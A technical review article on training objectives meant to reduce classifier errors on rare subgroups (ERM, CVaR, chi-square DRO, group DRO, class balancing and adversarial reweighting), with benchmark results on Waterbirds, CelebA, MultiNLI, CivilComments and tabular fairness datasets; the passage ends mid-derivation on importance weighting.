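# Training on the Worst Cases: What Experiments Show About Errors on Rare Subgroups

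## Average loss, worst-group loss and tail loss

Engineers usually train a machine-learning classifier by adjusting its parameters to minimize its average loss over a set of labeled examples, a method statisticians call empirical risk minimization (ERM). The loss on an example is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability and large when it gives that label a low one. ERM often produces models that are very accurate overall, but some of them consistently fail on a small, recognizable part of their inputs, because a small part of the data contributes little to the average. Since 2018, researchers have tested objectives that put extra weight on the highest losses or on the worst group, and have compared them with ERM on a handful of shared datasets.

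Write ℓᵢ for the loss on training example i, and n for the number of examples. Average-loss training looks for the parameters that minimize

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ

so every example counts for exactly 1/n.

A group is a subset of the data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used a way of forming groups that most later experiments follow. They take an attribute that goes along with the label in most of the training data but does not define it (a spurious correlation) and cross it with the label. Two classes and two attribute values give four groups. Worst-group accuracy is then

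min over groups g of (examples in g that the model labels correctly) / (examples in g)

and worst-group loss is, likewise, the highest of the groups' mean losses. Group size plays no part in either measure, so a group of 180 test images can settle the score of a model tested on 20,000.

The photograph collection CelebA shows how far the two kinds of accuracy can part. The task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the attribute is gender. Blond men account for 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, or 0.85%. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, trained a standard image network on the average loss and got 95.6% accuracy overall and 47.2% on blond men, a little worse than a coin flip. Multiplying their group accuracies by the test-set counts in LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*,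 shows where the errors fall:

| CelebA group | Test images | Accuracy | Errors (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 9,767 | 95.1% | 479 |
| Men, not blond | 7,535 | 99.3% | 53 |
| Women, blond | 2,480 | 89.1% | 270 |
| Men, blond | 180 | 47.2% | 95 |

Blond men make up 0.85% of the data, so the model's 53% error rate on them lowers overall accuracy by 0.45 points. If the model classified every blond man correctly and nothing else changed, its overall accuracy would be about 96%. More than half of all errors are on non-blond women, even though the model is 95% accurate on them, so in average-loss training, reducing errors on that group can lower the loss the most.

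The group's small size also makes the measurement noisy. With 180 test images, each image changes the result by more than half a percentage point, and Sagawa and colleagues put the standard deviation for a similar model at 3.7 points. A gap of two or three points between methods on CelebA is therefore little evidence by itself that one is better.

### CVaR and groups that nobody has labeled

Group DRO minimizes the loss of whichever group is currently worst, so it needs group labels. Often nobody has labeled the groups or even listed them. In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) instead aim to control the worst-case loss over all subpopulations of a given size, whatever their members have in common, which requires no list of groups.

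The usual tool is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a risk measure familiar from finance. At level α it is the average loss over the worst fraction α of the examples. With 1,000 examples and α = 0.1, it is the mean of the 100 highest losses. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, write it as a maximum over weights:

CVaR(α) = max over w of Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ, where wᵢ ≥ 0, Σᵢ wᵢ = 1 and wᵢ ≤ 1/(αn)

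The cap on each weight determines how much CVaR concentrates on the highest losses. The weighted loss is as high as possible when the αn examples with the highest losses each get the maximum weight of 1/(αn) and the rest get none. At α = 1 the cap is 1/n, so all weights have to be equal and CVaR is the average loss. At α = 1/n all the weight goes to the single highest loss. In *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018), Duchi and Namkoong worked through two small statistical problems, estimating a mean and fitting a linear regression, each on data from a mixture of hidden populations. In these problems, as α shrinks, the CVaR solution moves from the ordinary average solution to the one that is best for the worst-off population. CVaR is one case of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), the general name for training against the worst reweighting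 in a permitted set.

CVaR looks well suited to unlabeled groups because it is at least as high as the mean loss of any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the data. Such a group has at least αn members, so spreading the weight evenly over them gives each member at most 1/(αn), which the cap allows. The group's mean loss is then one of the weighted sums over which CVaR takes the maximum, so it cannot exceed CVaR. If CVaR at α = 0.0085 is low on the CelebA training set, then the mean loss is low on its blond men and on every other set of 1,387 or more of its photographs, including sets that nobody thought to check. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) states this bound with α set to the smallest group's share, and adds that chi-square DRO, which is related to CVaR, gives an even looser bound.

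A bound helps only if it is low, and for plain accuracy this one is often empty. Count each error as a loss of 1 and each correct answer as 0. The worst fraction α then fills up with errors first, which gives

CVaR(α) of the error = min(1, average error / α)

On CelebA, the average error of 4.4% is about five times the blond men's share of the data, so the CVaR is 1, and the model could get every blond man wrong without exceeding the bound. The overall error would have to fall below 0.85% for the bound on a group that small to drop below 100%.

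The same formula also implies, as *Boosted CVaR Classification* proves, that among deterministic classifiers the one with the fewest errors on average has the lowest CVaR of the error, so training for average error is already optimal on this measure. The result does not apply to choosing at random among several models. Suppose five models are each 90% accurate and no two are wrong on the same example. Picking one at random for each prediction keeps the average accuracy at 90% but lowers the CVaR of the error at α = 0.1 from 1 to 0.2.

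In practice, training minimizes a continuous loss such as cross-entropy instead of the error count itself. A confident mistake adds more to this loss than a narrow one, so the average and the CVaR can favor different models. The result therefore does not rule out a benefit from CVaR training, but it does mean that any gain in worst-group accuracy has to come from how the continuous loss behaves during training, which can only be settled by experiment.

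What CVaR training does at each step is easier to see in an equivalent form, which *DORO* also gives:

CVaR(α) = min over η of [ η + (1/(αn)) Σᵢ max(ℓᵢ − η, 0) ]

The best η is the loss level that a fraction α of the examples exceed. Examples below that threshold don't affect the update, and the set of examples above it changes as the model changes.

### Class balancing

Class balancing also changes the weights, but it fixes them before training starts. With K classes, and n(y) examples in class y, it minimizes

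Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ, where wᵢ = 1/(K · n(yᵢ))

so that each class carries a total weight of 1/K. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, distinguish three ways to do it. Subsetting discards examples at random until every class is as small as the smallest. Upsampling keeps all the data and draws from each class equally often. Upweighting multiplies the loss on the smaller class by the ratio of the class sizes, and in expectation it is the same as upsampling.

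Class balancing is still average-loss training, but with different class proportions in the average. The weights depend only on the labels, so an example that the model gets badly wrong counts as much as an easy one from the same class. When class balancing matches a tail objective such as CVaR in an experiment, its success therefore cannot come from putting extra weight on the highest losses.

Balancing the classes can still help a rare group. In CelebA, the non-blond class is 5.7 times the size of the blond class. Balancing the two raises blond men's share of the total weight from 0.85% to 2.9%, without using any information about gender. Their share rises because they belong to the rarer class. A rare group in a common class loses weight instead. In the Waterbirds dataset, where landbirds are the more common class, balancing cuts the share of landbirds on water from 3.8% to 2.5%.

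Group balancing applies the same formula with groups in place of classes. It needs group labels, but its weights are also fixed, so it is still average-loss training.

### Four standard datasets

Most of the experiments use the same four datasets, two of images and two of text. The training-set counts below come from LaBonte and colleagues.

| Dataset | Class | Share of training set | Examples by attribute |
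|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird | 76.8% | land 3,498; water 184 |
| | Waterbird | 23.2% | land 56; water 1,057 |
| CelebA | Not blond | 85.1% | women 71,629; men 66,874 |
| | Blond | 14.9% | women 22,880; men 1,387 |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction | 33.3% | no negation 57,498; negation 11,158 |
| | Entailment | 33.4% | no negation 67,376; negation 1,521 |
| | Neutral | 33.3% | no negation 66,630; negation 1,992 |
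| CivilComments (four-group version) | Not toxic | 88.7% | no identity 148,186; identity 90,337 |
| | Toxic | 11.3% | no identity 12,731; identity 17,784 |

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds (all other birds). In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background, which leaves only 56 waterbirds on land, the rarest group according to Sagawa and colleagues. The table in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) appears to swap both the class names and the backgrounds, so it lists landbirds on water as the rarest group and landbirds as 23% of the data.

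The validation and test sets of Waterbirds split each class evenly between the two backgrounds so that they contain enough rare examples for a stable measurement. The validation set therefore holds 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the much larger training set. Few real applications would have such a balanced validation set, and Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning on a skewed one would be harder and noisier. They also reweight the average test accuracy to the training proportions, so the published averages reflect the skewed mixture. LaBonte and colleagues note that some bird labels are wrong, but researchers keep the uncorrected version so that results stay comparable.

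CelebA's imbalance is more concentrated in one class. The non-blond class has nearly equal numbers of women and men, and the only small group is blond men. In the training set, 24% of the women are blond, compared with 2% of the men.

The task in MultiNLI is to predict whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing"). The crowd workers who wrote the sentences often used these words for contradictions, and 76% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest. The classes are equal in size, so class balancing has no effect. Only 7% of the pairs contain a negation word, which makes the shortcut weaker than the background in Waterbirds.

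MultiNLI also shows that the worst group need not be the rarest. Entailments with a negation are the smallest group, and the average-loss model of Liu and colleagues got 80.4% of them right. It did worse on neutral pairs with a negation (67.9%) and on contradictions without one (77.0%), although the last group makes up 28% of the training set.

CivilComments contains reader comments on online articles, which the model classifies as toxic or non-toxic. The attribute is the mention of one of eight demographic identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religion, Black and White. One version of the dataset records only whether a comment mentions any of the eight, which gives the four groups in the table. The other, which Koh and colleagues introduced in the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020), treats each identity separately and scores a model by its lowest accuracy on toxic or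 non-toxic comments that mention any one identity. This gives sixteen groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities. Worst-group figures from the two versions are not comparable, even when both are reported as "CivilComments".

In the sixteen-group results of Liu and colleagues, the model trained on average loss mostly failed by missing toxic comments. The usual worry about this task is the opposite error, flagging harmless comments merely because they mention, say, Muslims. The model did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians, catching 57.4% of them, while it passed 96.3% of the non-toxic ones. Since 11% of comments are toxic, much of the problem looks like ordinary class imbalance.

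### Who has the group labels

A method's results depend heavily on how much its users know about the groups. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three conditions.

In the setting with the most group information, every training and validation example has a group label, which group DRO and group balancing require. The labels are used only for training and tuning, so the finished model has to classify new inputs without them. Labeling can be expensive because, for CivilComments, someone has to mark every identity that each comment mentions.

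In the middle condition, only the validation set has group labels. Engineers use that set to choose the learning rate, regularization strength and stopping point, and keep the version with the highest worst-group accuracy. The validation sets of the four datasets are two to ten times smaller than the training sets, so fewer examples need labels, but someone still has to know in advance which groups to look for. Papers often describe methods in this condition as working without group information, although only the training set lacks it. Idrissi and colleagues stress that every method in their comparison, including plain average-loss training, relied on a validation set with group labels.

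In the strictest condition, none of the data has group labels. Methods that operate on groups then have to use classes instead, and the natural substitute for worst-group accuracy in model selection is worst-class accuracy. Yang and colleagues treat this as the hardest and most realistic case. Class accuracy can miss large differences between groups. The CelebA model from the start of this section is about 86% accurate on the blond class as a whole, but an engineer with only that figure could not tell that accuracy is 89% for women and 47% for men.

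## Fairness without demographic labels: the 2018 autocomplete study

The company behind a speech recognizer rarely knows each user's accent, so it cannot tell from its data whether one accent gets much worse transcripts than the rest. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, proposed a tail objective for cases like this, where nobody has group labels. They also pointed out that, unlike a fixed collection of photographs, a product's training data can change because of the model's errors. People who get bad results stop using the product, so the next version of the model trains on data from fewer of them.

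### How a badly served group shrinks

Hashimoto and colleagues call this feedback loop disparity amplification and model it in rounds. Let λₖ(t) be the expected number of users from group k in round t, and Rₖ(t) their average loss under that round's model. Then

λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) · ν(Rₖ(t)) + bₖ

Here ν is the retention function, the fraction of users who stay at a given loss, and bₖ is the number of new users who join each round. Retention falls as loss rises. For example, if the loss is the error rate and ν(R) = 1 − R, a group whose queries fail 30% of the time loses 30% of its users each round. After every round the developers retrain on data from the current users, so a group's weight in training is its share of those users.

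Average-loss training can destabilize this loop even if the groups start out equal in size. Suppose the model outputs a single number θ. Users in one group want −1, users in the other want +1, and the loss is the squared distance. The average-loss solution is the mean of the data, which is 0 for equal groups, so every user has a loss of 1. Suppose also that retention is ν(R) = e^(−R), so 37% of users stay each round, and that new users exactly replace those who leave.

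Suppose the +1 group grows to 51% of users by chance. The mean moves to 0.02, which lowers that group's loss to 0.96 and raises the other's to 1.04. Retention becomes 38.3% for the larger group and 35.3% for the smaller one, and in the next round the larger group has 51.1% of the users. A small imbalance grows by a factor of 3/e, about 1.10, every round. It keeps growing until the model returns the mean of one group.

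For K groups with equal sizes and equal losses, the equal split is unstable when the sensitivity of the groups' losses to changes in their shares exceeds (1 − ν) / (−ν′/K). This threshold is large when retention barely responds to loss. In this example, the split is unstable because the sensitivity is 4 and the threshold is about 3.4. If the loss is the absolute distance instead, the best θ is the median, which jumps to the larger group's answer as soon as one group is larger, and no retention function can stabilize the equal split.

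All of this depends on the groups needing different parameters. If one setting of the parameters is best for every group, a small shift in their shares doesn't change the model, and the first quantity is zero. A model that can output only one number for everybody is about as far from this case as possible.

### The chi-square objective

To protect groups that nobody has identified, Hashimoto and colleagues train against the worst reweighting of the data within a certain distance of the original. Let w be the factor by which a reweighting changes an example's share of the total weight. The chi-square distance is the average of (w − 1)² over the original data, and the objective is

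R_dro(r) = max of the reweighted average loss, over all reweightings with chi-square distance ≤ r

A reweighting that moves all the weight onto a group with share α multiplies no example's weight by more than 1/α, so its distance is at most (1/α − 1)². As with CVaR, if developers set the radius r to this bound for the smallest group they want to protect, R_dro is at least as high as the mean loss of every group of that size or larger.

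The radius grows quickly as the protected groups get smaller, from 16 for α = 0.2 to 9,801 for α = 0.01. These values are far larger than the guarantee requires. Since w averages 1 and never exceeds 1/α, the average of w² is at most 1/α, so a radius of 1/α − 1 is enough, which is 4 for a 20% group and 99 for a 1% group. A developer who sets the radius to 9,801 to protect groups of 1% is training against every group down to about 0.01%, so in a dataset of 9,802 examples, the worst case could put all the weight on one of them.

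This objective also has an equivalent form that shows what it does in training:

R_dro(r) = min over η of [ √(1 + r) · √(average of max(ℓᵢ − η, 0)²) + η ]

Here too, examples below the threshold η have no effect. Above it, CVaR weights every example equally, whereas the square here makes the weight proportional to the excess, so an example 2 units above the threshold gets twice the weight of one that is 1 unit above. (Hashimoto and colleagues give the constant as √(1 + 2r), which matches a definition of the distance with a factor of ½ in front. Under the definition above, their constant doubles the radius.) In practice, they fix η, minimize the average squared excess by ordinary gradient descent, and tune η as a hyperparameter.

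The bound is close to the true value when members of each group have about the same loss and the groups differ from each other. It is loose when a group with low average loss has a tail of bad cases about as large as the smallest protected group. Training then focuses on that tail and may not help the worst-off group.

Hashimoto and colleagues prove that if R_dro stays low enough in every round of the feedback loop, each group's share stays above the assumed minimum, so the protection carries over to the next round. They concede that this condition is hard to verify in practice.

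### What they simulated and what they measured

The first test is a pure simulation in which each of two groups is a cloud of points in a plane. A logistic regression separates the points into two classes with a straight line. One line works well for both groups, but the best line for one group alone classifies only half of the other group's points correctly. Both groups start with 1,000 users and gain 1,000 per round, and users leave in proportion to their error rate.

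Under average-loss training, random fluctuations eventually give one group an advantage, and on most runs the other group's accuracy falls rapidly after about 300 rounds. By round 500 that group supplies almost none of the data. New users keep arriving, so a group that loses half its members each round levels off at 2,000 instead of vanishing, while a group with no errors grows by 1,000 every round. Chi-square DRO with a threshold matched to α = 0.2 kept accuracy at about 80%. Even when the minority was only 1% of the data, its accuracy was 75%, although the guarantee at that setting doesn't cover groups that small. However, the task suits the method, because a good compromise exists and there are no mislabeled points to take weight away from the minority.

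The second test used people. Hashimoto and colleagues took one set of tweets in African-American English and one in Standard American English from an earlier research project that had sorted tweets by their authors' estimated demographic group. They trained bigram models, which predict the next word from only the previous one, on 366,361 tweets, of which 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% were in African-American English. They used both average-loss training and chi-square DRO on each mixture, which produced ten autocomplete systems.

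Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then retyped ten tweets each by clicking on an on-screen keyboard while one of the systems suggested words. Each worker's tweets were all in one of the two dialects. Afterwards, the workers rated their satisfaction with the task from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing. Each combination of system and dialect had fifty workers, for a total of 1,000.

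Hashimoto and colleagues measured only survey answers. Nobody used a system for more than one session, so the study did not observe anyone leaving. A real online experiment would have been too expensive, so they simulated user numbers over time. They counted a yes to the question about future use as retention, interpolated between the five mixtures, and put the resulting curves into the equation for λₖ. The workers also did not necessarily belong to the groups they represented, because the experiment assigned them a dialect to retype regardless of what they spoke themselves.

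With chi-square DRO, the minority's median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 and its retention from 0.7 to 0.85, while both fell slightly for Standard American English. The simulated user counts moved the same way, and the differences compounded from round to round. These results are encouraging, but the sample was fairly small. With fifty answers, a retention rate of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 points, although the interpolation pools some information across mixtures.

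Under DRO the minority ended up more satisfied than the majority, which doesn't fit the theory, since an objective that only evens out losses shouldn't produce that result. The workers' comments suggest that people cared more about the completion of slang than of common words, so the training loss didn't quite measure user satisfaction. A bigram model also suits the argument unusually well, because it has one set of next-word probabilities for each preceding word, which both dialects must share. A model that could use the rest of the tweet to tell the dialects apart would have less of a tradeoff between them.

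Hashimoto and colleagues call the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the high-loss examples it protects may not come from the people who have suffered historical discrimination. They also note that outliers can easily resemble a minority, since both have high losses, and leave open whether any algorithm can be both fair to unknown groups and robust to bad data.

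### Adversarially reweighted learning

Two years later, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, tried to get around the outlier problem by restricting which examples can gain weight. Their method (ARL) trains two models in alternation. A learner does the classification task. An adversary receives each example's features x and label y, outputs a score f(x, y) between 0 and 1, and trains to make the learner's weighted loss as high as possible. The weight of example i is

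wᵢ = 1 + n · f(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σⱼ f(xⱼ, yⱼ)

so that every example keeps a weight of at least 1. The adversary never handles examples one by one. It can only raise the weight of a region that it can describe in terms of features and labels, and a linear adversary, the simplest kind, worked best. Mislabeled examples scattered at random over the data don't form such a region, whereas a demographic group might, if for example its members tend to live in certain zip codes.

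Lahoti and colleagues tested on three standard fairness datasets: Adult (predicting income), LSAC (law school data) and COMPAS (predicting whether a defendant reoffends). They removed race and sex from the inputs, tuned on overall performance only, and averaged ten runs. They measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. For the 2018 method, they report two versions, one with the threshold η tuned as Hashimoto and colleagues describe and one with η tuned for the best overall AUC. The table gives the AUC of the worst group.

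| Dataset | Average loss | Chi-square DRO, 2018 tuning | Chi-square DRO, tuned for overall AUC | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC | 0.790 | 0.638 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.572 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

Even with the better tuning, chi-square DRO only matched average-loss training on Adult, and on COMPAS and LSAC it was 6 to 11 points worse for the group it is meant to protect. Overall AUC on LSAC also fell, from 0.813 to 0.709. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that noisy labels caused the problem on COMPAS. In a separate test on Adult, they set the method for a group size of 20% and found that it got sharply worse once they flipped more than 20% of the labels. They give no such explanation for LSAC, where the drop was larger.

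ARL's gains are small, about one point on Adult and LSAC, and it loses 1.6 points on COMPAS. To explain the difference, Lahoti and colleagues tested how well a linear model can predict group membership from the features and the label. The model predicted race correctly for 90% of people in Adult, 94% in LSAC and 61% in COMPAS, which fits the idea that ARL helps when group membership can be predicted from the data. However, accuracy is a weak measure of this, since always guessing the largest group can also score high. The results for sex fit the idea less well, since the model was correct for 58% of people in LSAC and 78% in COMPAS.

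Much of ARL's benefit on Adult may come from a simpler effect, close to class balancing. Only 23% of people in the dataset belong to the high-income class, and ARL learned to give high weights to the whole class, including people the model already classified correctly. Lahoti and colleagues also tried fixed weights based on true group labels. For the smallest group in Adult, weighting by group alone raised AUC only from 0.875 to 0.883, while weighting by group and class together raised it to 0.932, most of the way to ARL's 0.942. So class seems to matter much more than group. Their main comparison doesn't include a model with class balancing alone, which would have settled the question.

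### Tabular data since 2024

The 2018 objective has done poorly in most later comparisons, and the size of the radius is one likely reason. In *Alpha and Prejudice*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) set α to the true share of the smallest group, which ranged from 2.74% to 9.46% across four datasets. At 2.74% the radius is about 1,260. Chi-square DRO had the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the methods on all four datasets, though CVaR was only slightly better on three of them. On CelebA, chi-square DRO got 46% on the worst group and 52% overall. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results to the large radius. Their own method gives weight to examples whose gradients point in the same direction as the average gradient of the highest-loss examples, so a high loss alone isn't enough for an example to get weight. It reached 91% on the worst group in CelebA. They didn't include an average-loss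 model, so their results don't show whether any of the robust methods beats ordinary training.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients*, did include one. They modified ARL by linking each example to a few others with similar gradients and letting linked examples share weight, which makes it harder for an isolated outlier to gain much weight. They tested this method on COMPAS, on insurance claims from BNP Paribas Cardif, and on hospital records from the MIMIC-III database, used to predict patients' future diagnoses. Each cell gives the worst group's result and then the overall result, in percent.

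| Dataset (measure) | Average loss | Chi-square DRO | ARL | Graph of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (AUC) | 41.1 / 64.3 | 44.2 / 56.1 | 44.3 / 56.2 | 44.9 / 57.2 |
| BNP (AUC) | 48.3 / 73.3 | 49.1 / 68.6 | 48.9 / 68.8 | 50.3 / 69.6 |
| MIMIC-III (top-20 accuracy) | 19.3 / 24.6 | 19.7 / 22.6 | 19.6 / 22.8 | 20.5 / 23.3 |

Every robust method in the table helped the worst group a little and hurt everyone else more. On COMPAS, chi-square DRO raised the worst group's AUC by 3 points and lowered the overall AUC by 8. An AUC below 50% means the ranking is worse than random, so the model was useless for the worst group on COMPAS before this gain and only slightly better after it. Luo and colleagues used group labels on the validation set to decide when to stop training, while Lahoti and colleagues used none. This may partly explain why chi-square DRO raised the worst group's AUC on COMPAS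 in Luo and colleagues' tests but lowered it in Lahoti and colleagues' tests.

Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) tested the objective most directly, in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*. They used TabPFN, a large pretrained network that takes a whole labeled table as input and predicts the labels of new rows. They formed groups by crossing an attribute with the label, as in Waterbirds, and averaged worst-group accuracy over five datasets. In this test they held the network and the trainable parameters fixed and varied only α in the chi-square objective. Worst-group accuracy was 47.3% at α = 1, which is plain average loss, 47.2% at 0.6, and between 37% and 38% at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. On ACS Income, a set of US census data, every value below 1 also did worse than the average loss.

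For smaller networks trained from scratch, Kim and colleagues list 44.7% for average loss and 47.8% for chi-square DRO on the same five datasets. The DRO figure comes from an earlier study, whose results typically varied by more than 2 points from run to run. On ACS Income, the two methods were nearly equal, at 63.2% and 63.0%.

Kim and colleagues got much better results by estimating the groups first. They clustered each class's training examples by TabPFN's internal representations, then ran group DRO, treating the clusters as groups. They also chose the stopping point by accuracy on the worst cluster, so neither training nor model selection used true group labels. This raised average worst-group accuracy on the five datasets from 47.9% for the unmodified TabPFN to 72.6%, slightly above the 71.8% of a smaller network trained with group DRO on the true groups. Mean accuracy across groups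 also rose, from 73.8% to 79.3%.

It is less clear how much of that gain comes from finding the right groups. Every cluster lies within a single class, so giving more weight to the worst cluster can also correct an imbalance between the classes. Fine-tuning all of TabPFN reached 69.0% with group DRO on the clusters but only 48.4% with a class-balanced loss, which suggests that class imbalance isn't the whole explanation. But Kim and colleagues used worst-cluster accuracy to choose the final model only in the group DRO run.

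Clusters can also miss the groups that matter. On the ACS Income data for Massachusetts, the unmodified TabPFN was 77.0% accurate on the worst group. That accuracy fell to 70.9% after adaptation with estimated groups and rose to 79.3% after adaptation with the true group labels.

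## Group DRO: training on the worst of several known groups

Kim and colleagues got their largest gains by running group DRO on groups they had estimated or already knew. Most researchers now use the version of group DRO that Sagawa and colleagues published in 2019. It assigns weights only to whole groups, so a few mislabeled photographs can't get much weight just because their losses are high.

With standard training settings, however, group DRO did little better than average-loss training on two of the three datasets Sagawa and colleagues tried. It worked well on all three only when they kept the network from fitting its training data perfectly.

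### The algorithm

Let L_g be the mean loss of group g. Group DRO minimizes the highest of these means, which is also a maximum over group weights:

max over g of L_g = max over q of Σ_g q_g L_g, where q_g ≥ 0 and Σ_g q_g = 1

The maximum puts all the weight on the worst group. An algorithm that did so at every step would jump from group to group, and Sagawa and colleagues saw instability in an earlier method of this kind. Their own algorithm shifts the weights gradually. It starts with equal weights and repeats three steps:

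1. Draw a batch of examples and compute the mean loss L_g of each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight q_g by exp(ηL_g), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the model's parameters by gradient descent on Σ_g q_g L_g, using the new weights.

Suppose four groups have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.5, and η is 0.1. One step raises the worst group's weight from 25% to 27.6%, and ten steps would raise it to 56% if the losses stayed the same. In practice, the worst group's loss falls as its weight grows, and other groups then gain weight.

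If the loss is a convex function of the parameters, the worst-group loss of the parameters averaged over T steps approaches the best possible value at a rate of 1/√T. In that case, training with some fixed set of group weights would also give the group DRO solution, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. The loss of a neural network is not convex, so suitable fixed weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which the best worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0.

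### Results with and without strong regularization

Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a pretrained image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, a pretrained language model, on MultiNLI. In the standard setting, they trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training data) on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. They then tried two kinds of regularization. First, they strengthened the L2 penalty, which adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss to discourage large parameters θ, by raising λ from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. Second, they stopped training early, after one epoch on the image datasets and three on MultiNLI. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the training set and then on the test set, in percent.

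| Dataset | Setting | Average loss (train / test) | Group DRO (train / test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 100.0 / 60.0 | 100.0 / 76.9 |
| | Strong L2 penalty | 35.7 / 21.3 | 97.5 / 84.6 |
| | Early stopping | 7.1 / 6.7 | 74.2 / 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 99.9 / 41.1 | 100.0 / 41.1 |
| | Strong L2 penalty | 40.4 / 37.8 | 93.4 / 86.7 |
| | Early stopping | 14.2 / 25.0 | 85.1 / 88.3 |
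| MultiNLI | Standard | 99.9 / 65.7 | 99.0 / 66.4 |
| | Early stopping | 78.6 / 66.0 | 83.3 / 77.7 |

In the standard setting, both methods fit nearly every training example, including those in the rare groups. Every group's loss is then close to zero, so there is no worst group to favor. The factor exp(ηL_g) is about 1 for every group, so the weights stop changing, and any weighted average of the losses is also about zero. The remaining errors are on new examples, and the training losses contain no information about them.

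A regularized network can't fit every training example, so the training objective determines which ones it gets wrong. Training on average loss leaves many errors in the rare group. On CelebA with the strong penalty, a network trained this way classified only 40.4% of the worst group's training examples correctly, compared with 93.4% for group DRO. Regularization also shrinks the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of group DRO's advantage remains on new images.

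Regularization alone therefore doesn't protect rare groups, and on Waterbirds it made average-loss training far worse. This also means that comparing the two methods within a regularized row exaggerates the benefit of group DRO. In a fairer comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned the penalty and stopping point separately for each method, and included group balancing as a baseline with fixed weights. The worst-group test accuracies were:

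| Dataset | Average loss | Group balancing | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

On the two image datasets, group balancing achieved almost nine-tenths of group DRO's gain, so most of the improvement there came from using group labels at all rather than from adjusting the weights during training. MultiNLI is different because its smallest groups are not always its hardest. Fixed weights seem to have put too much emphasis on a rare group and too little on the others, while group DRO could adjust its weights to the actual losses. Idrissi and colleagues got a similar result in their own experiments, with 78.0% for group DRO on MultiNLI. Group DRO's average accuracy was lower than that of average-loss training by 3.5 points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI.

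Idrissi and colleagues also confirmed that group DRO depends on regularization. When they allowed only models with a weak penalty and no early stopping, its worst-group accuracy fell by 10.3 points on average over four datasets. The same restriction lowered worst-group accuracy by only 1.5 points for models trained on a group-balanced subset of the data.

Even with a strong penalty, accuracy drops most from training to test on the smallest groups. On Waterbirds the drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. At the best value, C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but only from 86.7% to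 87.8% on CelebA.

Group DRO can work even when the groups aren't exactly right. In another CelebA test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant ones, such as eyeglasses and smiling. Group DRO over the resulting 64 groups still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four.

### Why weights lose their effect

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, had already found a similar problem with fixed weights. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, and weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights had a large effect on how many test images the network labeled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, most of the weighted models were indistinguishable from unweighted ones in this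 respect. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image's label, about the same as the 78% agreement among models that differed only in their random seed. (The first figure uses majority votes over nine runs, which removes some of the noise.)

For a linear classifier, the reason is the shape of the cross-entropy loss. When the model classifies an example correctly by a large margin z, the loss is about e^(−z). A weight w changes this to

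w · e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln w))

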